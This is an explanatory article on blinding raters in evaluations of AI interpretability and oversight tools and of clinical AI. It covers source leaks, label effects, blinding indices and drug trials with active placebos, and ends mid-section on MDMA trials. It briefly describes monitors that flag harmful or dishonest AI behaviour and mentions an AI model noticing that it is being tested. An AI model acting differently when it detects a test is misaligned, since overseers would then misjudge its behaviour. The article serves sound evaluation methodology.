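# Blinding in human evaluations of AI interpretability and oversight tools

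## What blinding means when people judge AI oversight tools

Blinding means keeping a person from knowing which method, model or treatment they are judging or receiving. The practice comes from medicine. *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, the commentary on a widely used guideline for reporting randomised trials, credits Benjamin Franklin with its first scientific use. He tested mesmerism, a popular eighteenth-century healing technique, by blindfolding people so they could not tell when he was applying it, and showed that it was a sham.

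AI researchers have a similar need, because many of their measurements depend on human opinion. They ask people, called raters, to score or compare items, for example by judging whether an explanation of a model's behaviour makes sense or which of two answers is better. A rater who knows an item's source, meaning the method, model or person that produced it, may rate what they expect instead of what they see. An oversight tool is anything that helps people check an AI system, such as an explanation method or a program that flags suspicious behaviour.

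Studies do not routinely blind raters to the source, even in medicine. *A framework for human evaluation of large language models in healthcare* (2024) covers 142 studies in which people judged the output of language models. Of these, 41 reported blinded ratings, 20 used unblinded ratings, and 80 did not report which they used.

### A blinded comparison and a possible leak

A sparse autoencoder is a small network that picks out directions in a language model's internal activity, called features, as candidate concepts. *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2024) tested whether features from a new "gated" design make as much sense to people as features from the older baseline. Five raters judged features from one language model and seven judged features from another. The raters saw the features in random order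 and weren't told which design had produced each one. For each feature, they looked for an explanation of its behaviour, mainly in the texts that activated it most strongly, wrote down any they found, and marked whether the feature was interpretable with "Yes", "No" or "Maybe".

Now suppose that the screen also shows how strongly the feature responds to each word. Baseline autoencoders systematically underestimate these strengths, and the gated design corrects the error. A rater who has spent months with both designs could learn to associate low numbers with the baseline. This is hypothetical, not a finding of the paper. The inference would be unreliable because strengths also vary between layers, but it would weaken the blinding if it were right more often than chance. Unmasking occurs when a rater correctly infers the source despite blinding, and a cue is any property of an item that helps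 the rater do so, such as the size of the numbers in this example.

A modest amount of unmasking could matter because the measured difference was small. With "No" counted as 0, "Maybe" as 1 and "Yes" as 2, the gated features scored 0.13 higher on average, with a 90% confidence interval from 0 to 0.26. There were 342 ratings, or about 171 pairs, so changing about 22 ratings from "Maybe" to "Yes" would produce the entire difference. Rajamanoharan and colleagues concluded only that the gated features were at least comparable.

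### What people judge

People more often judge ordinary text than features. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), 12 participants recruited through the website Prolific read factual claims together with two evidence documents, a model's verdict, its numerical certainty and three competing explanations of that verdict. The explanations had the headings A, B and C so that participants could infer nothing about how each was produced. In other evaluations, people judge a model's answers to questions, or critiques, in which a person or an AI points out errors in someone else's answer.

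Flagged transcripts are a further case. A monitor is a system that reads an AI's outputs or actions and flags those that look harmful or dishonest, and people then decide whether the flag was right. (An AI model that notices that someone is testing it poses a different problem, because there the guessing is done by the system under test and not by its judge.)

Neutral headings hide a method's name but not its writing style, so a researcher in the field may still recognise the method within two sentences. A Prolific participant who has never heard of the competing methods couldn't connect the style to a name.

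### Four precautions that people run together

Suppose a study compares two AI critics by having each review half of a set of 200 answers. Random assignment means that chance decides which critic gets which answer. Hiding the assignment means that whoever selects and cleans up the answers does not know which critic will get the next one. An engineer who knows that a garbled answer will go to the critic they helped build may decide that it is not a fair test item and drop it. The two critics would then no longer face comparable work, even though the assignment was random.

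Trial researchers call this second precaution allocation concealment, and the CONSORT commentary says it "should not be confused with blinding". Allocation concealment protects the assignment until a participant enters a group and is always possible, whereas blinding protects what happens afterwards and is sometimes impossible. For example, a patient will know whether a blood sample came from the ear or the thumb. Trials with poor or unclear concealment have produced larger estimates of treatment effects, so the commentary asks for envelopes that stay opaque even when held to the light. In an AI evaluation, a file name or the order of files in a folder is more likely than an envelope to reveal the assignment.

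Most people use "blinding" to mean blinding the rater. Less attention goes to blinding the analyst, who turns the ratings into a result. An analyst who knows the sources can pick the favourable outcome measure or find reasons to exclude inconvenient data. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024) illustrates how much such choices can change a result. It compares 50 autoencoder features with 50 features from a transcoder, a related kind of network that imitates one component of the language model. The researchers shuffled the features and judged all of them before looking up which network each came from. They found 41 of the transcoder features and 38 of the autoencoder features interpretable, and called the two about equal. But they also noted that 6 of the 41 and 16 of the 38 seemed to respond to a single word or word fragment regardless of context. An analyst who excluded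 such features as too trivial would report 35 against 22. Either rule is defensible, so the analyst should not choose between them knowing which one favours their own method.

The phrase "double blind" does not specify which of these precautions a study took. The CONSORT commentary cites a survey of 200 trials described as double blind. The researchers who ran them reported 18 different combinations of blinded groups, and about one in five trials had not blinded participants, healthcare providers or data collectors. The term is just as vague in AI evaluation. *Use of Open-Source Large Language Models for Automatic Synthesis* (2025) uses the heading "Double-Blind Experts Evaluation" for a test in which three physicians rated summaries of patients' imaging records labelled A, B and C, with each letter standing for the same model throughout. If a fixed code like this leaks, it reveals which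 model wrote every summary. Raters can also form an opinion of "B" over several cases without learning which model it is, though this was unlikely here because no physician rated summaries for more than two patients.

### Who can be blind, and to what

Blinding comes in degrees. *Blinding in Clinical Trials* (2021) lists 11 groups of people whom a trial can blind, including pharmacists and manuscript writers, and notes that they can be blinded to things other than the treatment, such as the purpose of the study. In the DeepMind comparison, raters were only partly blinded. Because of a debugging issue, they scored one group of features separately and so knew which part of the language model those features came from, but they still did not know the design of the autoencoder.

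| What people judge | Who can be blind to the source | Who usually cannot |
|---|---|---|
| Features and explanations | Raters, analysts | Whoever builds the display |
| Model answers | Raters, analysts | Whoever collects the answers |
| Critiques | Raters who check whether the alleged errors are real | The critique's author, if human |
| Flagged transcripts | Reviewers who decide whether the behaviour was harmful | Staff who run the monitor |
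| Work done with a tool | Graders of the finished work | The user of the tool |

When reviewers judge flagged transcripts, evaluators also need to mix in unflagged ones and remove the flags. Otherwise, reviewers know before reading that some system found each transcript suspicious.

Blinding is difficult in the last row, because an auditor who investigates a model with an explanation tool knows that they have the tool and that colleagues in the other group don't. Medical trials have the same difficulty with pain, which patients report themselves. *SPIRIT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, a companion guideline for trial protocols, says that when patients and carers cannot be blinded, the people who assess the outcome often still can be, unless the patient is the assessor. Similarly, an auditor who reports how helpful the tool was is assessing the outcome without being blinded.

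Even when auditors know whether they have the tool, a separate grader can score their written findings without knowing, provided that someone first removes remarks such as "the heat map pointed to". Surgical trials do something similar when an outside observer judges photographs of the wound, since surgeons cannot be blind to the operation they perform. An outcome that leaves little to opinion is better still, such as whether the auditor found a flaw that the organisers had planted. Blinding the assessor matters less for such outcomes, much as it matters little in a medical trial when the outcome is death. Neither approach blinds the auditors, though, and those who believe in their tool may work longer. Users can be blind only where both groups see the same interface and the difference is in what it presents. For example, one viewer can show two different sets of features, or one group can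 receive a placebo explanation, which looks real but carries no information about the case.

### Three kinds of cue

Some cues, such as fonts, file names and the number of decimal places, have nothing to do with quality, and an organiser can easily remove them. In *AI for evidence-based treatment recommendation in oncology* (2025), three blood-cancer specialists rated answers from five language models after the researchers had removed model names, metadata and formatting and put all the texts into one font and layout. This is a light form of style normalisation, which means rewriting or re-rendering all items into one style. None of the specialists reported recognising a model, which is some reassurance, but a rater with a vague hunch may not mention it. A guess question, which asks each rater to guess the source, would be a firmer test.

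Other cues are part of the quality being evaluated. A rater may recognise a model because it is right more often or writes more clearly, and removing that cue would remove what the evaluation is meant to measure. A guess based on correctness does no harm to the rating of the item that prompted it, since the rater has already seen that the answer is correct. But it can harm the ratings of later items if the rater decides that this is the good model and stops checking. Such guesses also make answers to the guess question hard to interpret. Patients who recover tend to guess that they got the real drug, and CONSORT 2025 leaves tests of blinding off its list of required items partly because nobody can distinguish such a guess from one caused by failed blinding.

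Length and citations may make an explanation more complete and easier to check, or they may be padding and decoration. In *The Utility of LLMs in Recommender Systems Explanation Evaluation* (2026), people rated explanations of why a system had recommended something, and word count had a rank correlation of 0.458 with their ratings. The correlation alone doesn't show whether the longer explanations were better. However, the same raters most liked a set of explanations whose statements about the user's preferences and the system's workings could not have been factually correct, so they were not rewarding accuracy. *Plausibility as Failure* (2025) describes how depth and the number of references raised evaluators' satisfaction with chatbot answers even where credibility and quality were doubtful.

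These mixed cues are hard to deal with because every way of handling them has a drawback. If one method typically produces 300 words and another 80, leaving the texts unchanged reveals their source. Cutting both to 80 words hides the source but may remove the detail that made the first method useful. Having a language model rewrite all the texts in one style can add errors or correct ones that were in the originals. Raters may also favour long texts without guessing their source, and even perfect blinding does not remove this bias.

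### How a guess changes a rating

In *A simple blinding index for randomized controlled trials*, Petroff, Bacak and colleagues (2024) describe the purpose of blinding as preventing knowledge of the allocation from affecting outcomes. On that view, a rater's correct guess about the allocation is harmless if they would have given the same score anyway. A correct guess could change the score for at least three reasons.

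Expectation is the most familiar source of bias. A rater who believes the new method is better will read an ambiguous feature charitably, and a "Maybe" category makes this easier. The transcoder researchers worried about a similar bias in their own case studies, where they tried to work out what a feature responds to by tracing its connections to other features. They argue that someone who has already seen the texts that activate the feature will look for connections that fit, pass over those that don't, and so overrate the method. They therefore hid the texts from themselves. They then noticed that features near the model's input often stand for single words, so a list of the active ones revealed much of the hidden text. In six stricter case studies, they did not allow themselves to use that information either.

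Loyalty is a particular risk in interpretability research because the raters are often the inventors. When Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread, compared autoencoder features with individual neurons, the blinded annotator was one of the authors. For *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024), two of the authors inspected the features together. Authors do this work partly because few other people can read the feature displays. But the people who know a method well enough to judge its output are also the most likely to recognise it, and they have the largest stake in the result.

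Knowing the source can also make raters too harsh. A doctor who thinks a text came from a chatbot may look for invented facts that they would never look for in a colleague's letter, and an author may mark down their own method to be fair. Ye, Mitchell and colleagues (2026), in *The Alberta Quality Assessment Tool*, a checklist for bias in studies of medical chatbots, treat beliefs about AI in general or about a particular model as a possible source of bias in ratings. They add that simple blinding may fail because stylistic markers can reveal the source, and that researchers should check whether it worked.

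The change in a rating that comes from the rater's belief about the source, with the item held fixed, is the label effect. If it grows in proportion to the rater's confidence, the resulting bias in a comparison of two methods is roughly

bias = L × (p_new − p_old)

where L is the label effect of being certain that an item comes from the new method instead of the old one, p_new is the average probability that raters give to "new" when the item really is new, and p_old is the same probability when the item is old. A blinding index, a number computed from raters' guesses, is a way of estimating the gap in the brackets. Say, purely for illustration, that the DeepMind raters had put the chance of "gated" at 65% for gated features and 35% for baseline ones, and that certainty was worth 0.4 points on the scale from 0 to 2. The bias would be 0.4 × 0.30 = 0.12, nearly all of the 0.13 that the study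 measured. With suspicious raters and an L of −0.4, the true advantage would instead be about 0.25. The guesses would look identical in the two cases, so a guess question alone cannot tell which way a result has moved.

Measuring L takes a different experiment, in which people rate the same item under different labels. Comparing a blinded round with an unblinded one is not enough if anything else changes between them. In *Real World Human-LLM Interactions* (2026), physicians first rated answers from three models knowing which model wrote each one, and later rated answers without names. The later round used different questions and added an answer written by a human researcher, so a shift in the scores could also come from the questions, the added answer or the physicians' practice.

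## A heart-scan trial that measured its own blinding

Petroff and colleagues point out that most randomised trials never check how well their blinding worked. *Blinded, randomized trial of sonographer versus AI cardiac function assessment* (He, Kwan and colleagues, 2023) did check, and it reports the raters' guesses in enough detail for anyone to redo the calculations. The trial was about the ejection fraction, the percentage of its blood that the heart's left ventricle pumps out with each beat. Doctors use it to decide, for example, whether a patient needs an implanted defibrillator.

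Normally a sonographer, who performs ultrasound scans, makes an initial measurement by tracing the outline of the ventricle on the video. A cardiologist then reviews the tracing, adjusts it if necessary and reports the final figure. The trial tested whether an AI could do the initial tracing as well as a sonographer.

### How the trial hid the source

The researchers took 3,769 scans that a Los Angeles hospital had made in the summer of 2019 and asked 25 sonographers to trace them again. They excluded 274 because the images were too poor to trace, then randomly assigned the remaining 3,495. Because the exclusions came first, nobody could drop a scan to make the AI look better. Ten cardiologists reviewed the AI's tracing of 1,740 scans and a sonographer's tracing of the other 1,755, in the hospital's usual reporting software.

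The AI can trace every heartbeat in a video, whereas sonographers in busy laboratories often trace just one. A cardiologist who saw every beat traced would have known at once that the tracing came from the AI, so the researchers showed the AI's tracing of a single representative beat. Sonographers also measure some hearts from one angle and others from two, so the researchers gave the AI group the same mix. In both groups, about 64% of the scans had measurements from only one angle.

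Clinical guidelines recommend measuring several beats, which people rarely have time to do but an AI can do easily. The number of traced beats could therefore reveal whether a person or the AI had done the tracing, but it also affects the quality of the measurement. Showing only one beat hid this cue and removed an advantage the AI would have in ordinary use. The trial compared one AI-traced beat with one sonographer-traced beat, which is narrower than testing whether the AI or the sonographer would serve a hospital better. This restriction probably worked against the AI, so it is unlikely to explain a result in the AI's favour.

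The researchers couldn't hide the outline, because the cardiologists were judging it. If the AI's outlines were unusually smooth, or it tended to choose a different moment in the video, an experienced cardiologist could have learned to notice this.

### The result, and why beliefs could have affected it

The main outcome was how often the cardiologist changed the ejection fraction by more than 5 percentage points. This happened with 16.8% of the AI's tracings and 27.2% of the sonographers', a difference of 10.4 points with a 95% confidence interval from 7.7 to 13.2. The researchers had designed the trial to show that the AI was no worse than the sonographers, and the AI did better.

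This outcome depends on a cardiologist's decision to leave a tracing alone, so the cardiologist's opinion of AI can influence it. Borfitz (2023) reports in *Blinded, Randomized Clinical Trial Suggests AI ‘Near-Ready For Prime Time’* that David Ouyang, who led the trial, warned that unblinded reviewers who like AI may be "gentler" when they assess it. In this trial, a tracing left alone out of gentleness would have counted as a success for the AI.

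Another outcome offers a partial check on whether the trial's cardiologists were merely lenient with the AI. The researchers compared each final figure with the one a cardiologist had reported when the patient had the scan, before the trial. The average gap was 6.3 points in the AI arm and 7.2 in the sonographer arm. Leniency would have left more of the AI's errors in place, so the gap should have been larger in the AI arm. The old figures were imprecise too, but there is no obvious reason why their errors would favour the AI.

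After finishing each scan, the cardiologists had to guess who had made the initial tracing or say they were unsure.

| Initial tracing by | Guessed AI | Guessed sonographer | Unsure | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 557 | 427 | 756 | 1,740 |
| Sonographer | 418 | 573 | 764 | 1,755 |

The cardiologists guessed right 1,130 times, guessed wrong 845 times and were unsure 1,520 times. That means 57% of their guesses were right. Random guessing would produce between about 944 and 1,031 correct answers out of 1,975 in 95% of cases, so 1,130 is far more than luck would explain.

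In the European Society of Cardiology's press release about the trial, *Artificial intelligence assessment of heart function is superior to sonographer assessment* (2022), Ouyang said that the cardiologists "couldn't tell the difference". That is a little too strong, because in their article He and colleagues acknowledge a "small signal" that the cardiologists were right more often than wrong.

### Bang's index

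He and colleagues summarised these guesses with a blinding index that the statistician Heejung Bang and others proposed in 2004, which has a separate value for each arm:

Bang's index = (right guesses − wrong guesses) / all answers in that arm

This is (557 − 427) / 1,740 = 0.075 for the AI arm and (573 − 418) / 1,755 = 0.088 for the sonographer arm. The article's text swaps the two values, which makes little difference here because they are close.

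An index of 0 means that right and wrong guesses were equally common, 1 means that everyone guessed right, and −1 means that everyone guessed wrong. "Unsure" answers count only in the denominator, so they pull the index towards 0. In the AI arm, for example, the index would be 130 / 984 = 0.13 if it covered only the scans on which a cardiologist guessed. Including the 43% of answers that were "unsure" lowers it to 0.075.

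### Why one arm is not enough

*Unmasking three blinding indices for randomized controlled trials* (Muñoz Laguna, Kolahi and Bang, 2025) discusses a trial of acupuncture for nerve damage caused by diabetes, in which nearly all the patients believed they were getting real acupuncture. All 42 patients who received it guessed correctly, so Bang's index for that arm is 1, which on its own would suggest that blinding failed completely. Of the 21 patients who received sham acupuncture, 19 also guessed that theirs was real, which gives an index of (2 − 19) / 21 = −0.81. The two results together suggest that the patients could hardly tell the treatments apart, and that those in the real arm were right only because nearly everyone guessed "real".

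This pattern is common. *Blinding Measured* (Moroz, Freed and colleagues, 2013) reviewed 54 acupuncture trials and found it in 25 of them. *Successful Blinding or Wishful Thinking?* (2026) describes a similar tendency among patients given placebo spinal manipulation. Researchers call it wishful thinking, although patients may just assume that anything resembling a treatment is one. Raters evaluating texts could similarly assume that an AI wrote everything they read. They would then be right about all the AI's texts without having noticed anything about them.

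A belief that is equally common in both arms adds little bias, because it shifts both averages by about the same amount. *Random guess and wishful thinking are the best blinding scenarios* (Bang, 2016) demonstrated this with simulated trials of 500 people per arm. In one set of simulations, the treatment had no effect, but people who believed they had received it reported outcomes 0.2 standard deviations higher on average, and people who believed they were in the control arm reported outcomes 0.2 standard deviations lower.

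When 60% of each arm guessed right, 20% guessed wrong and 20% were unsure, the useless treatment appeared to have an effect of 0.16. This agrees with the formula for bias in the previous section, since the label effect and the gap in beliefs between the arms are both 0.4. When 60% of each arm believed they had received the treatment, the bias was zero.

Wishful thinking produced a bias of up to 0.07 in simulations where the treatment had a true effect of 0.3 and people's exaggeration grew with their outcome. Under the same conditions, unmasking in both arms produced a bias of up to 0.54, which is larger than the true effect.

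### The Simple index

Petroff and colleagues proposed an index that compares the arms directly. It is the share of guessers in one arm who name a given source, minus the share in the other arm who name the same source:

Simple index = (share guessing "AI" when it was the AI) − (share guessing "AI" when it was a sonographer)

In the heart-scan trial, the index is 557 / 984 − 418 / 991, or 56.6% − 42.2%, which gives 0.14. Muñoz Laguna and colleagues calculate a 95% confidence interval from 0.10 to 0.19. In the acupuncture trial, the index is 100% − 90.5%, or about 0.10, with an interval from −0.01 to 0.29. Because the trial was small, that interval is wide enough to include both no unmasking and a fair amount of it.

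Unlike Bang's index, the Simple index still works when the arms differ in size. If a study gives two thirds of its patients the treatment, a sensible patient with no other information will guess "treatment", and Bang's index will move away from 0 in both arms even though the blinding is intact. The Simple index will stay at 0. However, it cannot show whether one source was easier to recognise than the other.

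The index has no category for "don't know" answers. Petroff and colleagues prefer not to offer that option, since people who have no idea can pick at random, though they admit that some may leave the question blank. For studies that did offer it, they suggest splitting the "don't know" answers equally between the two guesses. In the heart-scan trial, this gives (557 + 378) / 1,740 − (418 + 382) / 1,755 = 0.08, instead of the 0.14 that comes from dropping those answers.

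The choice between 0.08 and 0.14 depends on how well the unsure cardiologists would have guessed if forced to. Dropping them makes sense if they would have guessed as well as their colleagues, and dividing them makes sense if they had no idea. The true value is probably in between, because a person with a faint hunch may well say "unsure".

### James's index

The oldest of the three indices, which James and colleagues proposed in 1996, rewards uncertainty. In a two-arm study it comes down to:

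James's index = [1 + D + (1 − D) × K] / 2

where D is the share of all answers that were "don't know", and K compares the number of wrong guesses with the number expected by chance:

K = (share of guesses that were wrong − share expected to be wrong) / share expected to be wrong

In the heart-scan trial, D is 1,520 / 3,495 = 0.435. Of the 1,975 guesses, 845 were wrong, a share of 0.428. The cardiologists guessed "AI" 975 times and "sonographer" 1,000 times, for 984 AI tracings and 991 sonographer tracings. If their guesses were unrelated to the source, the expected share of wrong guesses would be (975 × 991 + 1,000 × 984) / 1,975², which is 0.500. K is therefore (0.428 − 0.500) / 0.500 = −0.144, so wrong guesses were 14% less common than expected by chance. The index is [1 + 0.435 + 0.565 × (−0.144)] / 2 = 0.68.

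The index is 0 when everyone guesses right and 1 when everyone says "don't know". Researchers usually treat values above 0.5 as a success, because random guessing produces 0.5 when nobody says "don't know". But random guessing produces a higher value as more people say they are unsure. With 43.5% unsure, random guessing by the rest would have produced 0.72. The trial's 0.68 is slightly worse than that, so comparing it with 0.5 makes the blinding look better than it was.

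The three indices can give very different values for the same data. The last two rows of this table are invented cases that Petroff and colleagues use to criticise the older indices. Muñoz Laguna and colleagues calculated the values in those rows. The Simple index here leaves out "don't know" answers.

| Answers | Bang (each arm) | Simple | James |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heart-scan trial | 0.075 and 0.088 | 0.14 | 0.68 |
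| Acupuncture trial | 1 and −0.81 | 0.10 | 0.44 |
| In each arm, 15 right, 0 wrong, 85 unsure | 0.15 and 0.15 | 1 | 0.85 |
| Everyone wrong, nobody unsure | −1 and −1 | −1 | 1 |

In the third row, every rater who guessed was right, so some raters probably did know the source. James's index still indicates excellent blinding. In the last row it indicates perfect blinding, although the raters told the two sources apart every time and only swapped their names.

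Something close to this happened in *AI-Generated Exposure Hierarchies for Body Dysmorphic Disorder* (2026). Raters saw 18 pairs of therapy plans, each with one plan by ChatGPT and one by an expert, and had to pick out ChatGPT's. One of the three raters was right only once. That is too rare to be bad luck, so the rater had evidently noticed a difference between the sources but misjudged which was which. Such a mistake can bias a comparison even though it isn't unmasking, because a rater who looks down on AI would then consistently mark down the expert's plans.

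### "Don't know" answers and the 0.2 cutoff

How many people say "don't know" depends heavily on how they are asked. In a heart-procedure trial by Petroff and colleagues, patients at every site chose from the same three answers, but 8 of 28 patients (29%) said they didn't know at one site, compared with 52 of 72 (72%) at another. The researchers attribute this difference to the way staff and patients talked to each other.

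Bang's index is sensitive to how many people answer "don't know". If all the cardiologists had guessed, and had been right as often as those who did, the two values would have been 0.13 and 0.16 instead of 0.075 and 0.088. If 72% had been unsure, the values would have been about 0.04. An organiser can therefore get a reassuringly low index by making "don't know" the easy answer.

He and colleagues describe values between −0.2 and 0.2 as "typically considered good blinding". This cutoff is only a convention. Moroz and colleagues, who used it to sort acupuncture trials, explain that it rests on the authors' consensus and "should not be interpreted as an absolute indication of blinding effectiveness". Bang calls it an ad hoc threshold. *Between-group differences in resting-state functional connectivity within the brain’s extended triple-network* (2026), a chiropractic trial, used a more lenient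 cutoff of 0.3.

Such cutoffs are hard to fail when as many answers are unsure as in the heart-scan trial. Bang's index for the AI arm would have stayed below 0.2 until about 68% of the guesses were right, and James's index would have stayed above 0.5 until about 88% were right.

Another common rule is that researchers may claim unblinding if the confidence interval for Bang's index excludes 0 (Lensen, Afroz and colleagues, 2026, *Evaluating blinding in trials of endometrial scratching*). *Probiotic supplementation for anxiety symptoms in people with Parkinson’s disease* (2026) lists both this rule and the 0.2 cutoff, as if they were compatible. The two rules lead to opposite conclusions about the heart-scan trial. Both of its values are well under 0.2, but Muñoz Laguna and colleagues calculate intervals of 0.04 to 0.11 and 0.05 to 0.12, both of which exclude 0.

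The interval rule also has a weakness because it penalises large studies. With 100 raters in an arm, half right and half wrong, the interval runs from −0.20 to 0.20, so a small evaluation can pass because it has too little data to detect a leak. It is better to report the six counts and an interval, then consider how much a leak of that size could affect the results.

### Could the leak explain the result?

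The formula from the previous section gives a rough answer. Suppose cardiologists who guessed the source were certain, and those who were unsure gave each source a 50% chance. The average probability they gave to "AI" was then 0.54 for the AI's tracings and 0.46 for the sonographers', a gap of 0.08. The label effect would have to be 10.4 / 0.08, or about 130 percentage points, to produce the entire 10.4-point difference. That is impossible, because the rate of changes cannot fall by more than 100 points.

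Using the larger gap of 0.14 lowers the required label effect to about 72 percentage points. But the cardiologists substantially changed only 27% of the sonographers' tracings, so leniency toward the AI could not have lowered its rate of substantial changes by anywhere near that much. Unmasking could have shifted the result slightly in either direction, but it could not have produced it. This comparison is much stronger evidence of that than the index being below 0.2.

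The same calculation would be much less reassuring for a study with a small effect. In the DeepMind comparison of autoencoder features, a gap of 0.08 and a label effect of 0.4 would account for about a quarter of the measured advantage.

The totals also don't show how accuracy varied between the cardiologists. Overall, they made 285 more correct guesses than wrong ones. Each of the ten reviewed about 350 scans on average, so one person who always recognised the source could have accounted for the whole difference while the other nine guessed at random. All ten could also have guessed slightly better than chance.

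*Is blinding in studies of manual soft tissue mobilisation of the back* (2024) shows that a pooled blinding index can hide differences between raters. The trial's outcome assessors had indices of 0.09 and −0.10 as a group, but one assessor answered "don't know" every time and another had indices of 0.27 and −0.23. If a leak comes from a single rater, the evaluator can repeat the analysis without that person.

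### Splitting the results by guess

He and colleagues also compared the AI with the sonographers separately for each answer to the guess question. The numbers below are the cardiologists' average change to the ejection fraction, in percentage points, so lower is better.

| Cardiologist's answer | AI's tracings | Sonographers' tracings | Difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| "AI" | 3.64 | 3.82 | −0.18 (−0.91 to 0.54) |
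| "Sonographer" | 3.38 | 4.00 | −0.62 (−1.21 to 0) |
| Unsure | 1.85 | 3.56 | −1.72 (−2.26 to −1.17) |

They are somewhat reassured that the AI came out ahead in all three rows. A sceptic could point out that most of its advantage comes from the scans where the cardiologists were unsure, and that it might have no advantage in the first row. An enthusiast could reply that blinding worked for the scans where they were unsure, so the AI's true advantage must be larger than the overall average of 0.97.

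None of the three interpretations accounts for when the cardiologists guessed. They guessed after correcting the tracing, so the correction may have influenced the guess. A cardiologist who accepts a tracing at a glance has little reason to wonder who drew it and will probably answer "unsure", while one who has just spent a minute repairing it is more likely to have a theory. The unsure group would then contain many tracings that needed little repair, whoever made them, and its results would be weak evidence about the effect of blinding.

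The data are consistent with this. Across both arms, the average change was 3.7 points both when the cardiologists guessed "AI" and when they guessed "sonographer", and 2.7 points when they were unsure.

Suppose, as an extreme case, that the cardiologists assumed large errors must come from software, and answered "AI" after every substantial correction and "sonographer" otherwise. The rate of substantial changes would then be 100% in both arms among scans with the answer "AI" and 0% in both arms among the rest. Splitting the results by guess would hide the difference between the arms, even though the overall rates were still 16.8% for the AI and 27.2% for the sonographers.

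Lensen and colleagues compared scratching the lining of the womb, which was meant to improve the chance of pregnancy, with a sham procedure. The scratching did not work. Some of the women did not guess which procedure they had received until the end, when they knew whether they were pregnant. Of the 58 who guessed the real procedure, 14 had conceived (24%). Of the 50 who guessed the sham, one had conceived (2%).

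Taken at face value, these figures would mean that believing in the treatment makes a woman twelve times as likely to conceive. The more plausible explanation is that women who became pregnant concluded that they must have had the treatment. (Overall, early and late guesses differed little in this study, because few women conceived.)

The table from the heart-scan trial is therefore weak evidence. When the cardiologists guessed "AI", they changed the AI's tracings by 0.26 points more, and the sonographers' by 0.18 points less, than when they guessed "sonographer". This does not support the idea that they were more lenient with tracings they attributed to AI. But the figures come from the same late guesses, so they don't reliably estimate the label effect either. Bang recommends such splits only as an exploratory or secondary analysis.

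### A study that asked for the guess first

Two years later, *Deep learning approach for screening neonatal cerebral lesions on ultrasound in China* (Lin, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested an AI system that looks for severe brain damage in newborns. The system picks out the most informative images from an ultrasound video and makes a diagnosis. For each case, a senior radiologist was randomly given material from either the AI or a junior radiologist. The senior radiologist guessed the source before making a diagnosis, whereas in the earlier trial the guess came afterwards.

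Across 1,519 readings, three senior radiologists were right about the source 407 times, wrong 378 times and unsure 734 times. When they guessed, they were right 52% of the time, which is consistent with chance.

Lin and colleagues report Bang's indices of 0.007 for the AI arm and −0.031 for the junior arm. The minus sign appears to be a mistake. With 757 readings in the AI arm and 762 in the junior arm, those values would mean about 18 more wrong guesses than right ones overall, but the totals have 29 more right than wrong. An index of +0.031 for the junior arm would fit the totals. Both values are close to 0 either way, so the conclusion doesn't change. But this is the second study out of two in which the indices in the text don't match the counts, and readers could discover that only because the counts were published.

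The senior radiologists revised 5.5% of the AI's diagnoses and 20.7% of the junior radiologists'. Leniency towards the AI is unlikely to explain this difference, because the seniors' final diagnoses agreed with the reference diagnosis about equally often in both arms (97.5% of cases with the AI's material and 97.9% with the juniors'). If they had been accepting the AI's mistakes, agreement in the AI arm should have been clearly lower.

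The radiologists guessed before making their own diagnosis, so the diagnosis could not influence the guess. The quality of the material still could, because they had already seen it and may have spotted an obvious error. Their guesses also don't reflect anything they noticed later, while making the diagnosis. Petroff and colleagues recommend asking late enough for a leak to show up but before the treatment has had a noticeable effect. The senior radiologists typically took only 6 seconds to make a diagnosis from the AI's material and 8 from the juniors', so there may have been no such moment.

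Asking the question early can also weaken the blinding. A radiologist who has to guess the source before every diagnosis will start looking for cues, and will diagnose with that guess in mind. An evaluator could limit this by asking early for a random subset of items and late for the rest, much as Lensen and colleagues did with their patients. Comparing the ratings in the two groups would then show whether the early question had changed them.

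## Drug trials in which side effects reveal the treatment

The cardiologists in the heart-scan trial had few clues about who had traced each heart. Patients in a drug trial can have many more clues about whether they received the drug, because many drugs cause a dry mouth, drowsiness or a racing heart and a sugar pill does not. Some researchers therefore use an active placebo, which imitates a treatment's noticeable side effects without its intended effect.

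### Antidepressants against atropine

Tricyclics, an older family of antidepressants, dry the mouth. Atropine also does this but doesn't treat depression, so several teams between 1961 and 1984 put it in their placebo pills to keep a dry mouth from revealing the treatment. *Active placebos versus antidepressants for depression* (Moncrieff, Wessely and Hardy, 2009) combined nine such trials, with 751 patients in total. The antidepressants improved mood by 0.39 standard deviations more than atropine did (95% confidence interval 0.24 to 0.54).

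Much of that advantage came from one trial with an effect of 1.1, in which only 9% of the placebo group improved after eight weeks. The reviewers suspected that its raters were not blind and that its outcomes were reported selectively. Without that trial, the advantage falls to 0.17, with an interval from 0.00 to 0.34.

Moncrieff and colleagues suggest that unmasking may inflate the results of ordinary antidepressant trials. Their figures support this only weakly, because the review did not compare atropine with an inert pill. Several of the reviewed trials also lasted four weeks or less, which may be too short for the full benefit to appear.

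Atropine did not hide the drug perfectly either. In one trial, side effects were still more prominent with the antidepressants. In two others, the assessors guessed the treatment slightly better than chance, though luck could explain it. In one of these two, a hospital director and a ward doctor rated nearly the same patients. The drug's advantage was 0.14 by the director's ratings and 0.63 by the doctor's. Both gave better ratings to patients they believed were taking the drug. Their beliefs may have affected their ratings, or they may have guessed "drug" whenever a patient got better.

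An active placebo can also distort a trial if it treats the condition being studied. For example, if atropine relieves depression, comparing an antidepressant with it will underestimate the antidepressant's effect. Some unblinded studies suggested that atropine might relieve depression, but a randomised trial found no difference in mood between related drugs that act on the brain and those that act elsewhere in the body. *Placebo and Side Effects Confound Clinical Trials on New Antitussives* describes a painkiller trial in which the researchers concluded that atropine might relieve pain. It also raises an ethical objection to giving people side effects for no medical benefit.

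Participants may guess which treatment they received even when the control drug has similar side effects. *Maintenance of Blinding in Clinical Trials and the Implications for Studying Analgesia* describes a pain trial that compared morphine and another painkiller with lorazepam, a sedative that causes similar sleepiness and dizziness. About two thirds of the participants guessed correctly.

### MDMA and the US regulator

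MDMA, also known as ecstasy, alters mood and perception for several hours. Lykos Therapeutics asked the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to approve the drug, combined with psychotherapy, for post-traumatic stress disorder. In the company's two main trials, patients received the same psychotherapy with either MDMA or an inert placebo. An interviewer then scored the severity of their symptoms.

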